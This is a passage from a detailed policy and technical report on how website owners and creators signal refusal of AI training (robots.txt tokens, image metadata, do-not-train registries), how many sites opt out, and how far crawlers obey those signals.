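Some of the criticism concerns procedure. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and Kelley's has no formal standing at the IETF, yet four of the largest AI companies backed it before the working group had discussed it. Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, called this "the antithesis" of the standards process (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). Cooper thinks the token may become the de facto standard whatever the group decides. Once thousands of sites have added it to their files, the group would find it hard to choose anything else.

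The companies answer that site owners need not wait for the whole vocabulary. Google argues that the token lets them use the agreed definition of training while talks about the other categories continue, and describes it as a response to publishers, civil society groups and regulators who asked for an industry-wide control. OpenAI stresses that the token saves site owners work and encourages other AI providers to adopt it. The case for releasing the finished part early is reasonable, since the group is more than a year past its deadline. But the definition of search was also mostly agreed, and the companies left it out. Google and Microsoft account for almost the entire web search market, and Cooper points out that they could have given sites a simple way to allow search and refuse training.

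Springer also objects that the draft treats training as permitted until an owner refuses it. An owner who leaves out the token has technically expressed no preference, but a company can still treat that as permission.

Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, called the token "window dressing". He noted that the companies have not promised to stop buying content from third-party scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. This seems the more serious objection. Kelley's token expresses a preference about use, so in principle it applies to the river article however a company obtained it. But Microsoft has promised to honour the preference "as it crawls", and a copy that it buys from a data seller doesn't pass through its crawler. For the token to cover purchased copies, the seller would have to record it when fetching the page,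 or the buyer would have to check the newspaper's robots.txt before training. Kessler, who writes for companies that buy web data, advises them to ask whether their suppliers' software reads the token. Bannister still sees some use in the token, as "one other arrow" in a publisher's quiver.

The token is easy for the many developers outside the four companies to adopt, though that doesn't give them a reason to obey it. They don't need to register or make an agreement with anyone, and software that already reads robots.txt needs only a small change to look for one more name.

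### When one site's signals disagree

Suppose it is the summer of 2027, and all four companies honour the token as announced. The newspaper's owner allowed Google-Extended some years ago so that its articles could appear in Gemini's answers. Its hosting service later added a Content Signal. On a lawyer's advice, the owner then published a TDMRep file that reserves the whole site, and finally added the token, with an exception for the press page. Its robots.txt now looks like this:

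```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no

User-agent: Google-Extended
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

Whether a developer may train on the site's content now depends on which signals its software reads:

| Developer | Signal that decides | River article | Press photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft | the token | refused | allowed |
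| Google | Google-Extended | allowed | allowed |
| One that reads only Content Signals | ai-train=no | refused | refused |
| One that reads only TDMRep | the site-wide reservation | refused | refused |
| One that reads only crawling rules | the asterisk group | not refused | not refused |

Google's result is probably not what the owner wanted. The owner most recently refused training, but the older rule allowing Google-Extended overrides that refusal because Google treats the explicit rule as more specific. A robots.txt file doesn't show when the owner wrote each rule, so Google can't tell that the permission is out of date.

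A developer who reads all the formats could treat any refusal as final. This would protect the river article everywhere, but it would also cancel the permission for the press photograph, which the newspaper wants people to use. It would also rule out deals with individual companies. If the newspaper had sold Google a licence, the explicit rule for Google-Extended would be a sensible way to exempt Google from a general refusal, and Google's order of precedence would produce the right result.

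A site can send conflicting signals even when its owner wrote only one of them. Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents feature converts web pages into a simple text format for AI agents. According to the documentation of Nuxt SEO, a toolkit for website developers, Cloudflare passes on a site's own Content Signals header if there is one, and otherwise adds a header that allows search, AI input and training. The newspaper put its signal in robots.txt and never set a header, so an agent that requests the river article in this format receives it with permission to train on it.

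## Marks inside files and do-not-train registries

A freelance photographer who sells a picture to a few newspapers may find it at 20 web addresses a year later, because blogs and social media users have copied it. The photographer can't edit those sites' robots.txt files, but can put a refusal in the picture file itself or in a do-not-train registry, a central list of works or websites whose owners refuse AI training, which developers check before they train. Owners who run their own sites have less need of either option. Open Future's *Considerations of opt out compliance policies* (2024) points out that signals tied to a web address are simpler and cheaper for them.

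### Refusals written into a picture

A picture file has room for metadata, which is information that viewers don't see, such as the photographer's name. One metadata field, called PLUS Data Mining, takes a value from a fixed list. Before sending the picture to the newspapers, the photographer can fill in the field with an image editor or a program such as ExifTool. In simplified form, the entry looks like this:

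```
plus:DataMining = DMI-PROHIBITED-GENAIMLTRAINING
```

One value of the metadata field forbids training generative AI but does not restrict other data mining. Other values forbid all AI training or all data mining. A developer's software has to read each file's metadata to check for the field, as IPTC does with every image it collects for its tracker.

A more elaborate mark builds on the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its software attaches a manifest to a file, which is a digitally signed record of where the file came from and how people have edited it. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has defined a statement about AI that can go into the manifest. Simplified, it might read:

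```
"cawg.training-mining": {
  "cawg.ai_generative_training": "notAllowed",
  "cawg.data_mining": "allowed"
}
```

The catalogue of data-use initiatives at datalicenses.pages.dev lists an Adobe tool that records a no-training preference in a file's credentials, so creators don't have to write it by hand. Software that reads the manifest checks the signature first, so it can detect whether someone has changed "notAllowed" to "allowed" or moved the record to a different picture.

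IPTC groups a third signal, noai, with these marks, although it isn't part of the file. DeviantArt, a site where artists share their work, introduced it in 2022. A site can put it in the code of a page, or send it in an HTTP header along with the picture:

```
<meta name="robots" content="noai, noimageai">
```

A crawler sees the tag when it visits that page. Someone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere leaves the tag behind.

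### What strips the marks

Metadata is easy to lose. Some programs drop it when they save a new version of a picture, and a screenshot copies the image without it. Web platforms routinely discard it when they compress uploaded pictures, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, a technology-industry article that argues against such marks. The C2PA signature reveals changes to the record, but if someone deletes the whole record, the file looks as though nobody ever marked it.

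The technology industry has an interest in this argument, since its members would have to read the marks. But Open Future, a think tank that supports machine-readable opt-outs, makes the same point about C2PA in its *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026). It considers the marks useful for media that travel through managed channels, such as those between a picture agency and its customers. Agencies have more control than freelancers over how their images are distributed, which may explain why CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, defended IPTC metadata as an established and effective opt-out after a European Commission workshop in June 2026.

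A signature also doesn't prove ownership. It can confirm that a certain camera or program produced a file, but a photo agency may own the copyright. If the owner later sells the rights, copies already in circulation still carry the old preference, and newer copies may contradict them. Adding the owner's identity to the manifest would help, but the Disruptive Competition Project notes that C2PA left identity out of its design because human rights groups warned of the danger to journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents.

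Few people have used the CAWG statement so far. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) puts the number of signed images at fewer than 50. Bitkom is a German association of more than 2,300 digital companies and opposes the format, but Open Future also saw only limited use. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* explains that C2PA and PLUS each define their own vocabulary, so developers who want to read every mark also have to handle several vocabularies.

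Writers gain less from these marks than photographers do. IPTC's recommendations include embedding opt-outs in PDFs and e-books, but the metadata is lost when someone pastes the text of an article into another web page.

### One registry check from start to finish

A registry stores the refusal separately from the file, so nobody can strip it out. The photographer first claims the river picture as their own. The registry might take the claim on trust, ask for evidence such as the original camera file, or accept records from an agency that already knows who took each picture.

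It then stores a web address, an exact hash or a perceptual fingerprint so that developers can recognise the work. An exact hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, and changing one byte produces a completely different code. Software computes a perceptual fingerprint from how the picture looks, so a smaller or more compressed copy gets the same or a very similar one.

Later, a developer assembles five billion images for training. Its software looks up each image's address or computes its code, then sends these to the registry in bulk. The registry returns the matches, and the developer deletes those images before training. If the photographer changes the entry afterwards, the next developer to check will see the change.

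Bitkom objects that such lookups add delay and that checking items one by one doesn't scale to the whole web. The delay alone doesn't seem prohibitive, since checking five billion images at 10,000 lookups a second takes just under six days, and a developer could avoid the wait by downloading the list. Fingerprints need more computing, because the developer has to process every image and search for similar codes as well as identical ones.

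### Address, hash or fingerprint

The number of copies the developer finds depends on what the registry stores. Suppose six of the 20 addresses have the picture's original file unchanged, 12 have resized or compressed versions, and two have versions so heavily edited that no fingerprint would match them.

| The registry stores | Copies it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| one web address | 1 of 20 (5%) | misses the picture everywhere else |
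| an exact hash | 6 of 20 (30%) | misses every re-saved copy |
| a perceptual fingerprint | 18 of 20 (90%) | also matches some other pictures |

The photographer could register more addresses, but would have to find them and keep looking for new ones. Even if the photographer registered 19 of the 20, the developer would still train on the picture from the remaining address.

Fingerprints catch far more copies but also produce false matches. If one image in a million wrongly matches something in the registry, a developer who checks five billion images will remove 5,000 that nobody registered. That hardly matters to the developer, who keeps more than 99.99 percent of the collection, but it may matter to people who wanted their pictures included.

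Wrongly removing only one image in a million is hard with a large registry, because each of the developer's images could accidentally match any registered fingerprint. If the registry holds 80 million fingerprints, keeping wrong removals down to 5,000 requires a method that produces only about one false match in every 80 trillion comparisons, assuming that the errors are random. With one false match per million comparisons, an average image would match about 80 registered works by accident, and the developer would lose almost the entire collection.

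In practice, false matches are also more likely between pictures of the same scene. Hundreds of tourists may have photographed the river from the same bridge as the photographer. A stricter similarity threshold would wrongly match fewer of their pictures but miss more altered copies of the registered one.

The leading fingerprint for this purpose is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024. It combines codes that describe the content or its meaning, which can match altered copies, with one that checks whether a file is intact. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* argues that the ISCC can recognise a work despite compression, cropping and minor edits. Bitkom calls the ISCC outdated and prone to false matches, and says nobody has properly defined how similar two works must be to count as the same. Neither source gives an error rate, though whether the method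 is usable at this scale depends on it.

### Spawning and Media Manager

The best-known do-not-train registry came from Spawning, a company that also built Have I Been Trained, a website where artists could search for their work in training data. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that people used the website to opt out a little over 40,000 artworks. Platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as Shutterstock registered the other 79 million or more.

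All the images were in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion image addresses and captions that Stability AI had used to train its image generator Stable Diffusion. Identifying images by address suits such a collection, but it raises the photographer's problem. VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* reports that Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, asked what should happen if an artist's image is on a news site.

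Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* says that Stability AI used the list to remove registered images from the training data of two models, Stable Cascade and Stable Diffusion 3. Spawning named Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as a partner and expected other large developers to follow. It also published a software package that checks for several kinds of opt-out before training. datalicenses.pages.dev's *Spawning Data Diligence* dates the package's latest release to October 2024.

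Open Future found that by January 2026 the registry seemed unmaintained and was no longer open to the public. Open Future put the early entries at "several million", far below the 80 million announced in 2023, and didn't explain the difference. datalicenses.pages.dev's *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* describes the public site as under maintenance. Developers who want to honour the registered opt-outs may now have no way to look them up.

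On 7 May 2024 OpenAI announced plans for its own tool, Media Manager, which would let creators tell the company what they owned and whether it could use their works for training. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* says that the tool would use machine learning to identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video across multiple sources. The photographer would not have had to find all 20 copies. Critics objected at once. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*, quotes one musician's complaint that the offer ignored the material OpenAI had already scraped.

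OpenAI missed its own 2025 deadline for an opt-out tool. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reports that the last update came in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development, and that OpenAI then stopped mentioning it. A former employee told TechCrunch, as quoted in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), "I don't think it was a priority."

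Even a finished Media Manager would have covered only one company. If every developer built its own, the photographer would have to register the river picture thousands of times, which is worse than listing crawler names in robots.txt. The shared training token avoids this, but only for people who control a website.

### Plans for a European register

Since Spawning's registry faded, most work on registries has moved to Europe. TDM·AI, a system from the company Liccium, combines the ISCC with a public registry. Creators compute the code, attach a refusal and publish both. Developers compare the published codes with those of their training data and remove the matches, as Liccium explains in a dialogue hosted by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Open Future considers the design strong but noted in January 2026 that nobody was using it yet. In March, Sebastian Posth of Liccium proposed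 adding a decentralised registry to TDMRep, the site-based format for European opt-outs, according to Le Meur (2026).

A registry with a different purpose shows that the technology can run at a moderate scale. CommonsDB, a pilot funded by the European Commission, has recorded more than 6.6 million public-domain or openly licensed works, each with an ISCC. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) treats it as evidence that registries are viable. It is weaker evidence for opt-outs, because people may already use these works freely and owners have less reason to argue over them.

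The Commission also paid for a feasibility study, published in July 2026, of an opt-out registry. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study found a registry technically feasible. The study recommended a pilot first, with a central search tool connected to the industry or national bodies that would handle registrations. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* adds that the registry would not store works, run a licensing market or decide who owns what.

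The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) is a likely host for such a register because it already runs public databases of orphan works (those whose owners can't be found) and works no longer sold. Slides by Temmink (2025), who heads a service at the office, list "easing AI opt-out" among the aims of its new Copyright Knowledge Centre. The EUIPO's own study of May 2026 is more cautious. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study*, the office wants to link existing copyright databases through a service called CopyrightView and leave control of the data with its current holders. Keller and Posth go further, proposing that the EUIPO certify independent registries and offer one view across all of them.

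The Commission has not decided whether to build an EU registry. The Hellenic Copyright Organization reports in *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining* that the Commission will consider next steps in light of the study and the EUIPO's work. In October 2026, Creative Commons called for both a common standard and an EU registry in *Key Issues* (2026). STM, an association of academic publishers, warns in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies comply.

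### Whether one list can serve every developer

A registry's great advantage is that the photographer has to register the river picture only once, however many developers there are. Developers can find the refusal without visiting the newspapers' sites, even if they train on somebody else's dataset. They would need only one query, instead of searching the files of 20 sites.

But even a good public registry would not let developers skip those files. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, doesn't allow countries to make copyright protection depend on formalities such as registration. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission describes the registry as a complement to other opt-outs and promises not to circumvent the treaty. A newspaper that refuses training in robots.txt but never registers would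 still have refused, and a developer who checked only the registry would miss it.

Registering also takes work. An agency can upload a million records from its database, while a freelancer with 30,000 old pictures has to find, process and claim them. Ed Newton-Rex, founder of Fairly Trained, which certifies AI models trained with permission, told TechCrunch that most creators would never hear of Media Manager. When the British government considered a do-not-train registry as part of a wider opt-out plan, respondents said the burden on individuals and small businesses would be impossible at scale. The government has since shelved the plan.

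Bitkom points out that Spawning's list had no robust check of identity or ownership, so anyone could have entered someone else's pictures. A false entry does limited harm if the list only blocks training, since the work just drops out of some datasets. The harm would grow if developers also used the list to decide whom to pay, and TDM·AI already lets owners add licensing preferences. Agencies or authors' societies that run registries could check claims against what they know of their members' works, which is one reason Keller and Posth want many registries instead of one.

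Having many registries would also make the system less dependent on a single operator. When Spawning's registry became inaccessible, so did the refusals of everyone who had relied on it. If independent registries synchronise their records, as those in the CommonsDB pilot can, another operator could keep the entries available. Somebody would still have to decide what a developer should do when two registries have conflicting entries for the same picture.

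The closest familiar model is a telephone do-not-call list. In the United States, people register a number once, and telemarketers have to remove registered numbers from their calling lists at least every 31 days or risk fines. A phone number is easier to protect than a picture because it is the same wherever it appears, only one subscriber holds it at a time, and the subscriber notices unwanted calls. The photographer may never learn that a developer trained on the river picture. The law also requires telemarketers to check their list, whereas developers used Spawning's only if they chose to. Fraudulent callers still ignore the do-not-call list despite the fines.

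## Who sets the signals and how many sites send one

Few site owners use any available method to refuse AI training, and many existing refusals come from the company that hosts the site or supplies its software. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, uses the term "delegated consent" for cases where a platform or another intermediary sets the signal for its users.

### Opt-outs in five countries

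In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded, and 3,445,751 responded. A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, if it carried a signal such as ai-train=no or a TDMRep reservation, or if it refused AI use in plain language. Robots.txt files that block all crawlers didn't count, because they aren't specific to AI.

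Only 1.3 percent of sites (45,837) opted out. The share ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in Czechia. Counting sites whose files refuse every crawler as well raises the range to 1.19 to 4.03 percent.

To find out who had set each opt-out, Lawenda compared the sites' robots.txt files with the templates of platforms and hosting companies. Lawenda called a match a vendor default if the template includes the opt-out unless the owner removes it, and a vendor option if owners have to switch the template on. Files that matched no template but were identical on at least two sites probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda counted the rest as individual files.

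Vendor defaults produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs, 71 percent of the Slovak ones and 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries, where individual files were the largest group. Owners did not write all of those individual files by hand. Some differed from other files only in trivial ways, such as blank lines or the site's own name. When Lawenda ignored such differences, the share of listed sites with an individual opt-out file fell to between 0.23 and 0.44 percent, depending on the country. Owners may have composed these remaining files themselves.

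Among sites that opt out by naming crawlers, between 20 percent (Poland) and 42 percent (Slovakia) name only one operator's crawlers, which leaves these sites open to all other operators' crawlers.

### One default on thousands of shops

Shoptet hosts online shops, mainly in Czechia and Slovakia, and writes their robots.txt files. Its customers can set each of the three Content Signals. By default, the file allows search, disallows training and leaves AI answers unset.

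Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops' files and found that 23 had gained the Content-Signal line between August and September 2026. Shoptet probably released an update that added the line, since 23 shopkeepers are unlikely to have made the same decision within a few weeks.

Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent and the Slovak rate from 2.94 to 0.88 percent, not far above Germany's. In Lawenda's statistical models, platforms account for 90 percent of the difference between the Czech and German rates, so the higher Czech rate is weak evidence that Czechs worry more about AI than Germans do.

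Four vendors show how much depends on the initial setting:

| Vendor | Setting | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | on unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet | on unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% in its three main markets |
| Cloudflare | off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

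The figures for the two shop platforms are probably somewhat too high, because Lawenda identified the platforms' shops by their robots.txt files and so didn't count merchants who had replaced the file. But this omission can't explain such a large gap.

An opt-out setting that few customers use can still produce many refusals if the vendor is big enough. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, studied 14,638 sites that appeared in Google's top ten results and blocked Google-Extended. Nearly two thirds of them did so through Cloudflare's managed robots.txt. The site owner turns on one setting, and Cloudflare chooses which AI crawlers to refuse and adds rules for them, creating the file if the site has none. This spares a small newspaper the work of tracking crawler names, but the file covers only the crawlers that Cloudflare knows about.

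### Sites missing from Common Crawl's lists

Lawenda's lists are built from Common Crawl's archives, so they rarely include sites that refuse its crawler, CCBot. To measure how many opt-outs this leaves out, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the 493,505 that the Slovak registry publishes. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30 percent opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list. The list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

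Almost all of the difference comes from sites that block CCBot. These include 46 of the 47 sampled sites that use Cloudflare's managed file, which blocks CCBot and other crawlers. In the random sample, vendor defaults produced only 30 percent of opt-outs, so Shoptet dominates the Slovak list partly because other sites that opt out are missing from it. The other four registries don't publish their domains, and nobody knows how large the gap is there.

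IPTC avoids a similar error in its survey of publishers by counting those whose robots.txt blocked its crawler. Leaving them out would remove the publishers most likely to refuse AI.

### Why publishers' figures are so much higher

Many professional news sites refuse AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reliable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site, as did 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Archived files show that the share among reliable sites rose from 23 percent in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, to 50 percent by January 2024.

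Put next to other counts, these figures seem to describe a different web:

| Sites | What counts as refusing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable news (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | at least one AI crawler | 60.0% |
| Publishers (IPTC) | at least one of 63 crawlers | 49.1% |
| 1,000 most visited sites (*Web Crawler Restrictions*) | GPTBot | 25.2% |
| 100,000 most visited sites (same source) | GPTBot | 13.4% |
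| Misinformation (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | at least one AI crawler | 9.1% |
| Random Slovak domains (Lawenda) | any AI opt-out | 4.3% |
| Startups (Mehri and colleagues) | at least one training crawler | 3.2% |
| German domains on Common Crawl's list (Lawenda) | any AI opt-out | 0.7% |

The choice of sites affects the reported opt-out rate far more than the small differences in definition. Of the 131 German sites in Lawenda's data that rank among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3 percent opt out, about 45 times the overall German rate. Sites on the popularity list make up only about 1 percent of each country's sites, so they barely affect the national figure. Longpre and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, as Lawenda recounts. Of the 2,000 domains supplying the most text to three AI training collections, 26.5 percent had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4 percent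 of a random sample of domains in the same collections.

Popular sites have staff who can maintain a robots.txt file, and their text may be worth more to AI developers. Reputable publishers evidently follow news about crawlers. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 of the reputable sites went from partially to completely disallowing PerplexityBot. But popularity doesn't fully explain which sites restrict AI crawlers, since 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites placed no restriction on them.

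Site owners also want different things. More than 14 percent of popular news and politics sites refuse GPTBot, but only 4 percent of shopping sites do. Newspapers have more reason to refuse because they sell their text, whereas shops publish text to sell something else. Startups are closer to shops. In the sample that Mehri and colleagues studied, 98 files named GPTBot but only 11 sites blocked it on any page tested, so most sites that name the crawler let it in. The researchers have an interest in this finding because they run a company that measures visibility in AI answers, but anyone can check such files.

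Developers can still train on most of the web, but many of the sites with the most carefully checked text opt out. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues worry that misinformation will make up a larger share of what remains, although they didn't examine any training data.

### Which formats owners use

Nearly all opt-outs use robots.txt. In each of the five countries Lawenda studied, more than 93 percent of opt-outs relied mainly on crawler rules or Content Signals. At most 1.73 percent relied mainly on TDMRep, which was designed for European copyright law. Among about 500 publishers' sites, IPTC found a TDMRep file on nine, an ai.txt file on three and an RSL licence on two. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues examined about four million domains in *From robots.txt to ai.txt* and also found that robots.txt dominates, while files made for AI permissions are only beginning to spread.

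Content Signals are more widely used. A year after Cloudflare introduced them, they account for 81 percent of Czech opt-outs and 75 percent of Slovak ones. These come mostly from Shoptet, which suggests that a new format can spread quickly, regardless of its merits, if a platform adds it to its customers' files. Among the startups, 26 of 569 have a Content-Signal line.

### What refusing costs

Site owners who block AI crawlers may lose readers. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, studied 30 large news sites, including CNN and the New York Times. Of these, 24 blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt at some point. Because they started blocking at different times from mid-2023, the researchers could compare each site that had just blocked crawlers with sites that hadn't yet or never did. If the two groups' traffic would otherwise have moved in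 parallel, any gap that opens after the block is the effect of blocking.

They looked at the 12 weeks before and six weeks after each block, using three sources of traffic data. Converted from logarithms, their estimates are:

| Traffic data | Change in weekly visits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

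Comscore records the browsing of a panel of American households, so a drop in its data can't be a loss of crawler visits. But the intervals for the Comscore and Semrush estimates both include zero. Several checks support a real effect. Traffic moved in parallel before the blocks, 19 of the 24 sites changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time, and randomly assigned blocking dates produced no comparable drop.

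There is still reason to be cautious about the estimate, which is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The researchers also found no loss among publishers ranked 101 to 500. PPC Land (2026) reports that the first version of the paper estimated a loss of 23 percent of monthly visits, before the researchers switched to weekly data and updated their methods. The main analysis also stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews.

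The mechanism is uncertain too. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI systems mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting it. But blocking a crawler doesn't remove a newspaper from an already trained model within six weeks. If the loss is real, refusing live fetches or search crawlers seems a more likely cause than refusing training. This fits a study by Lin, which Liu cites, that found news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler.

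Many owners who refuse training seem to want the visibility that AI answers give them. Until 2026 a site could stay out of Google's AI Overviews only by losing ordinary search traffic. After an order from the British competition authority, Google introduced a separate setting, which it says does not affect search ranking, and opened it to all websites on 31 August. Liu couldn't observe the setting directly and instead looked for sites that kept their search position but disappeared from the overviews. After a week, more than 99.5 percent of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers were still being cited, and by mid-November there was no sign of large numbers of sites leaving later. News publishers who had written their Google-Extended rule by hand also stayed in the overviews.

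Two experiments that Liu cites found that AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40 percent on the searches where they appear. A publisher that opts out alone doesn't get those clicks back, because Google can still write the overview from a competitor's pages. Liu also notes that eleven weeks is a short period and that some owners may be waiting for others to move first. The regional newspaper would therefore probably lose little by refusing training, but it may lose readers if it refuses to appear in AI answers.

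### Whose choice a default expresses

Shoptet's default can protect a shopkeeper who knows nothing about opt-out formats or crawlers such as CCBot. It covers any developer whose software reads Content Signals. Lawenda notes that website consent notices often push users towards giving up their data, whereas these defaults favour the site owner.

But the shopkeeper may not have wanted this, or may not know about it. The shop platforms disagree about what their customers want. By default, IdoSell turns AI robots away, Shoptet refuses training but states no preference about AI answers, and Maho, which makes software for online shops, refuses training but allows AI answers. Maho describes its combination as "the one most merchants want" and warns that refusing AI answers usually reduces traffic. Similar merchants could therefore be visible or invisible to an AI assistant because of the software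 they chose years ago for other reasons.

Some site owners have no convenient way to state their preference. In a *Feature request* to Shopify, a user explains that merchants can't add a Content Signal without replacing the robots.txt file the platform maintains for them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), which covers more than 1,100 artists' websites, also treats control by hosting services as an obstacle for people who want to opt out.

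Defaults may give developers an excuse to ignore the signal. Lawenda points to earlier privacy signals such as Do Not Track, whose effect depended on whether the companies receiving them accepted them as the user's choice. It is also unsettled whether a platform's default is a valid reservation under European law. A platform could instead ask each new customer, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025. That would give better evidence of what each owner wants than a default with a clear notice, but it would reach fewer sites, and owners who signed up earlier would have to be asked separately.

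The same uncertainty applies to the 96 to 99 percent of listed sites that send no AI opt-out. Most sites have a place to put one, since Calvano (2025) reports in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that 94 percent of 12 million sites had a robots.txt file with at least one rule. But platforms write many of those files, and a platform that includes no opt-out leaves all its customers open to AI crawlers without asking them.

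Some owners whose robots.txt files have no rules for AI crawlers block them by other means. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, 486 reputable sites blocked both, and fewer than half had matching rules in robots.txt. Of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both, only one had such rules. Other owners without rules probably welcome AI systems, as many startups seem to. Counting files can't distinguish these groups from owners who have never considered the question. Lawenda proposes surveying people with sites on hosted platforms, beginning with whether they know the setting exists.

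## Whether crawlers obey: the measurements

Once the newspaper has published a refusal, its owner can check the server log to see which crawlers stay away. Researchers have done this more systematically, and their results range from near-perfect obedience to almost none. The results differ so much mainly because the researchers watched different kinds of visitors.

### What a server log can show

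A web server adds a line to its log for every request it receives. Suppose the newspaper refuses GPTBot and its log contains these lines, in simplified form:

```
10:14:02   203.0.113.7     /robots.txt    GPTBot
10:14:03   198.51.100.20   /news/river    GPTBot
10:14:09   192.0.2.61      /news/river    Chrome
```

Each line gives the time, the visitor's network address, the page and the name the visitor sent. The request at 10:14:02 looks like OpenAI's crawler reading robots.txt. The request a second later came either from OpenAI's crawler ignoring the refusal or from somebody else's program using its name. Visitors choose the names they send, and impostors often pick a well-known one. The visitor at 10:14:09 could be a reader using Chrome or a scraper posing as one.

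An owner can expose some impostors by comparing their addresses with those the real operator publishes. But *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found published addresses for only nine of the 21 AI crawlers it looked up. The other twelve included ClaudeBot and Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. For these twelve, an owner can at best check whether the address belongs to a plausible network.

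Some crawlers use names their operators haven't documented. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) counted about 45 million requests from a visitor called "Google". The name wasn't in Google's documentation, but TollBit traced its IP addresses to Google and saw the visitor appear when it asked Gemini to search a site. TollBit sells websites tools for charging AI bots, so it has an interest in finding such cases.

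Other visitors never identify themselves as crawlers, so a study that counts only named crawlers misses their traffic. *terms.txt* (2026) recounts an August 2025 Cloudflare report that Perplexity had used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that refused its declared crawler. When Seiden and colleagues served each visitor different facts, six of the 18 chatbots repeated details that only visitors with ordinary browser names had received. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi, seemed to rotate through a long list of such names.

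A log also can't show what happens to a page after the server sends it. It can help test whether GPTBot obeys a "Disallow" rule, but not whether a company respects a signal about use, such as Google-Extended or the shared training token.

### Four robots.txt files at Duke University

Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment, at Duke University. Seiden and colleagues cite it as evidence that some scrapers obey only some of the rules in robots.txt. The Duke researchers studied 40 days of logs from 36 websites and found 130 bots that identified themselves, including many that had nothing to do with AI. On one busy site, they published four increasingly strict robots.txt files in turn. The first was permissive, the second specified a pause between requests (a crawl delay), the third allowed access to only a limited part of the site, and the fourth disallowed all crawling.

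Each crawler's compliance ratio is the number of its requests that followed the rule divided by all the requests it made. When a site refuses all crawling, a crawler may still fetch robots.txt, so only those requests count as compliant. A crawler that reads the file and leaves scores 1.000, while one that reads it once and then fetches 99 pages scores 0.010.

| Rule | Requests that count as compliant | Average ratio |
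|---|---|---|
| Crawl delay | those made after a long enough pause | 0.618 |
| Limited access | those for the permitted part of the site | 0.314 |
| Full refusal | those for robots.txt itself | 0.261 |

Individual crawlers varied widely around the average of 0.261. Under the full refusal, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot all scored 1.000, while Bytespider, Applebot and headless browsers (browsers that a program controls without a screen) scored close to zero. Categories of bots also differed in whether they checked robots.txt, and AI search crawlers rarely did.

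### What the ratio counts as obedience

The Duke researchers concluded that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. That may be true, but the compliance ratio would tend to fall even if no bot reacted to the rules. Suppose a scraper never opens robots.txt and makes 100 requests. By chance, 70 of them come after a long enough pause, and 30 are for pages in the permitted part of the site. The scraper scores 0.70 for the crawl delay, 0.30 for limited access and zero for the full refusal, though it behaved the same way throughout.

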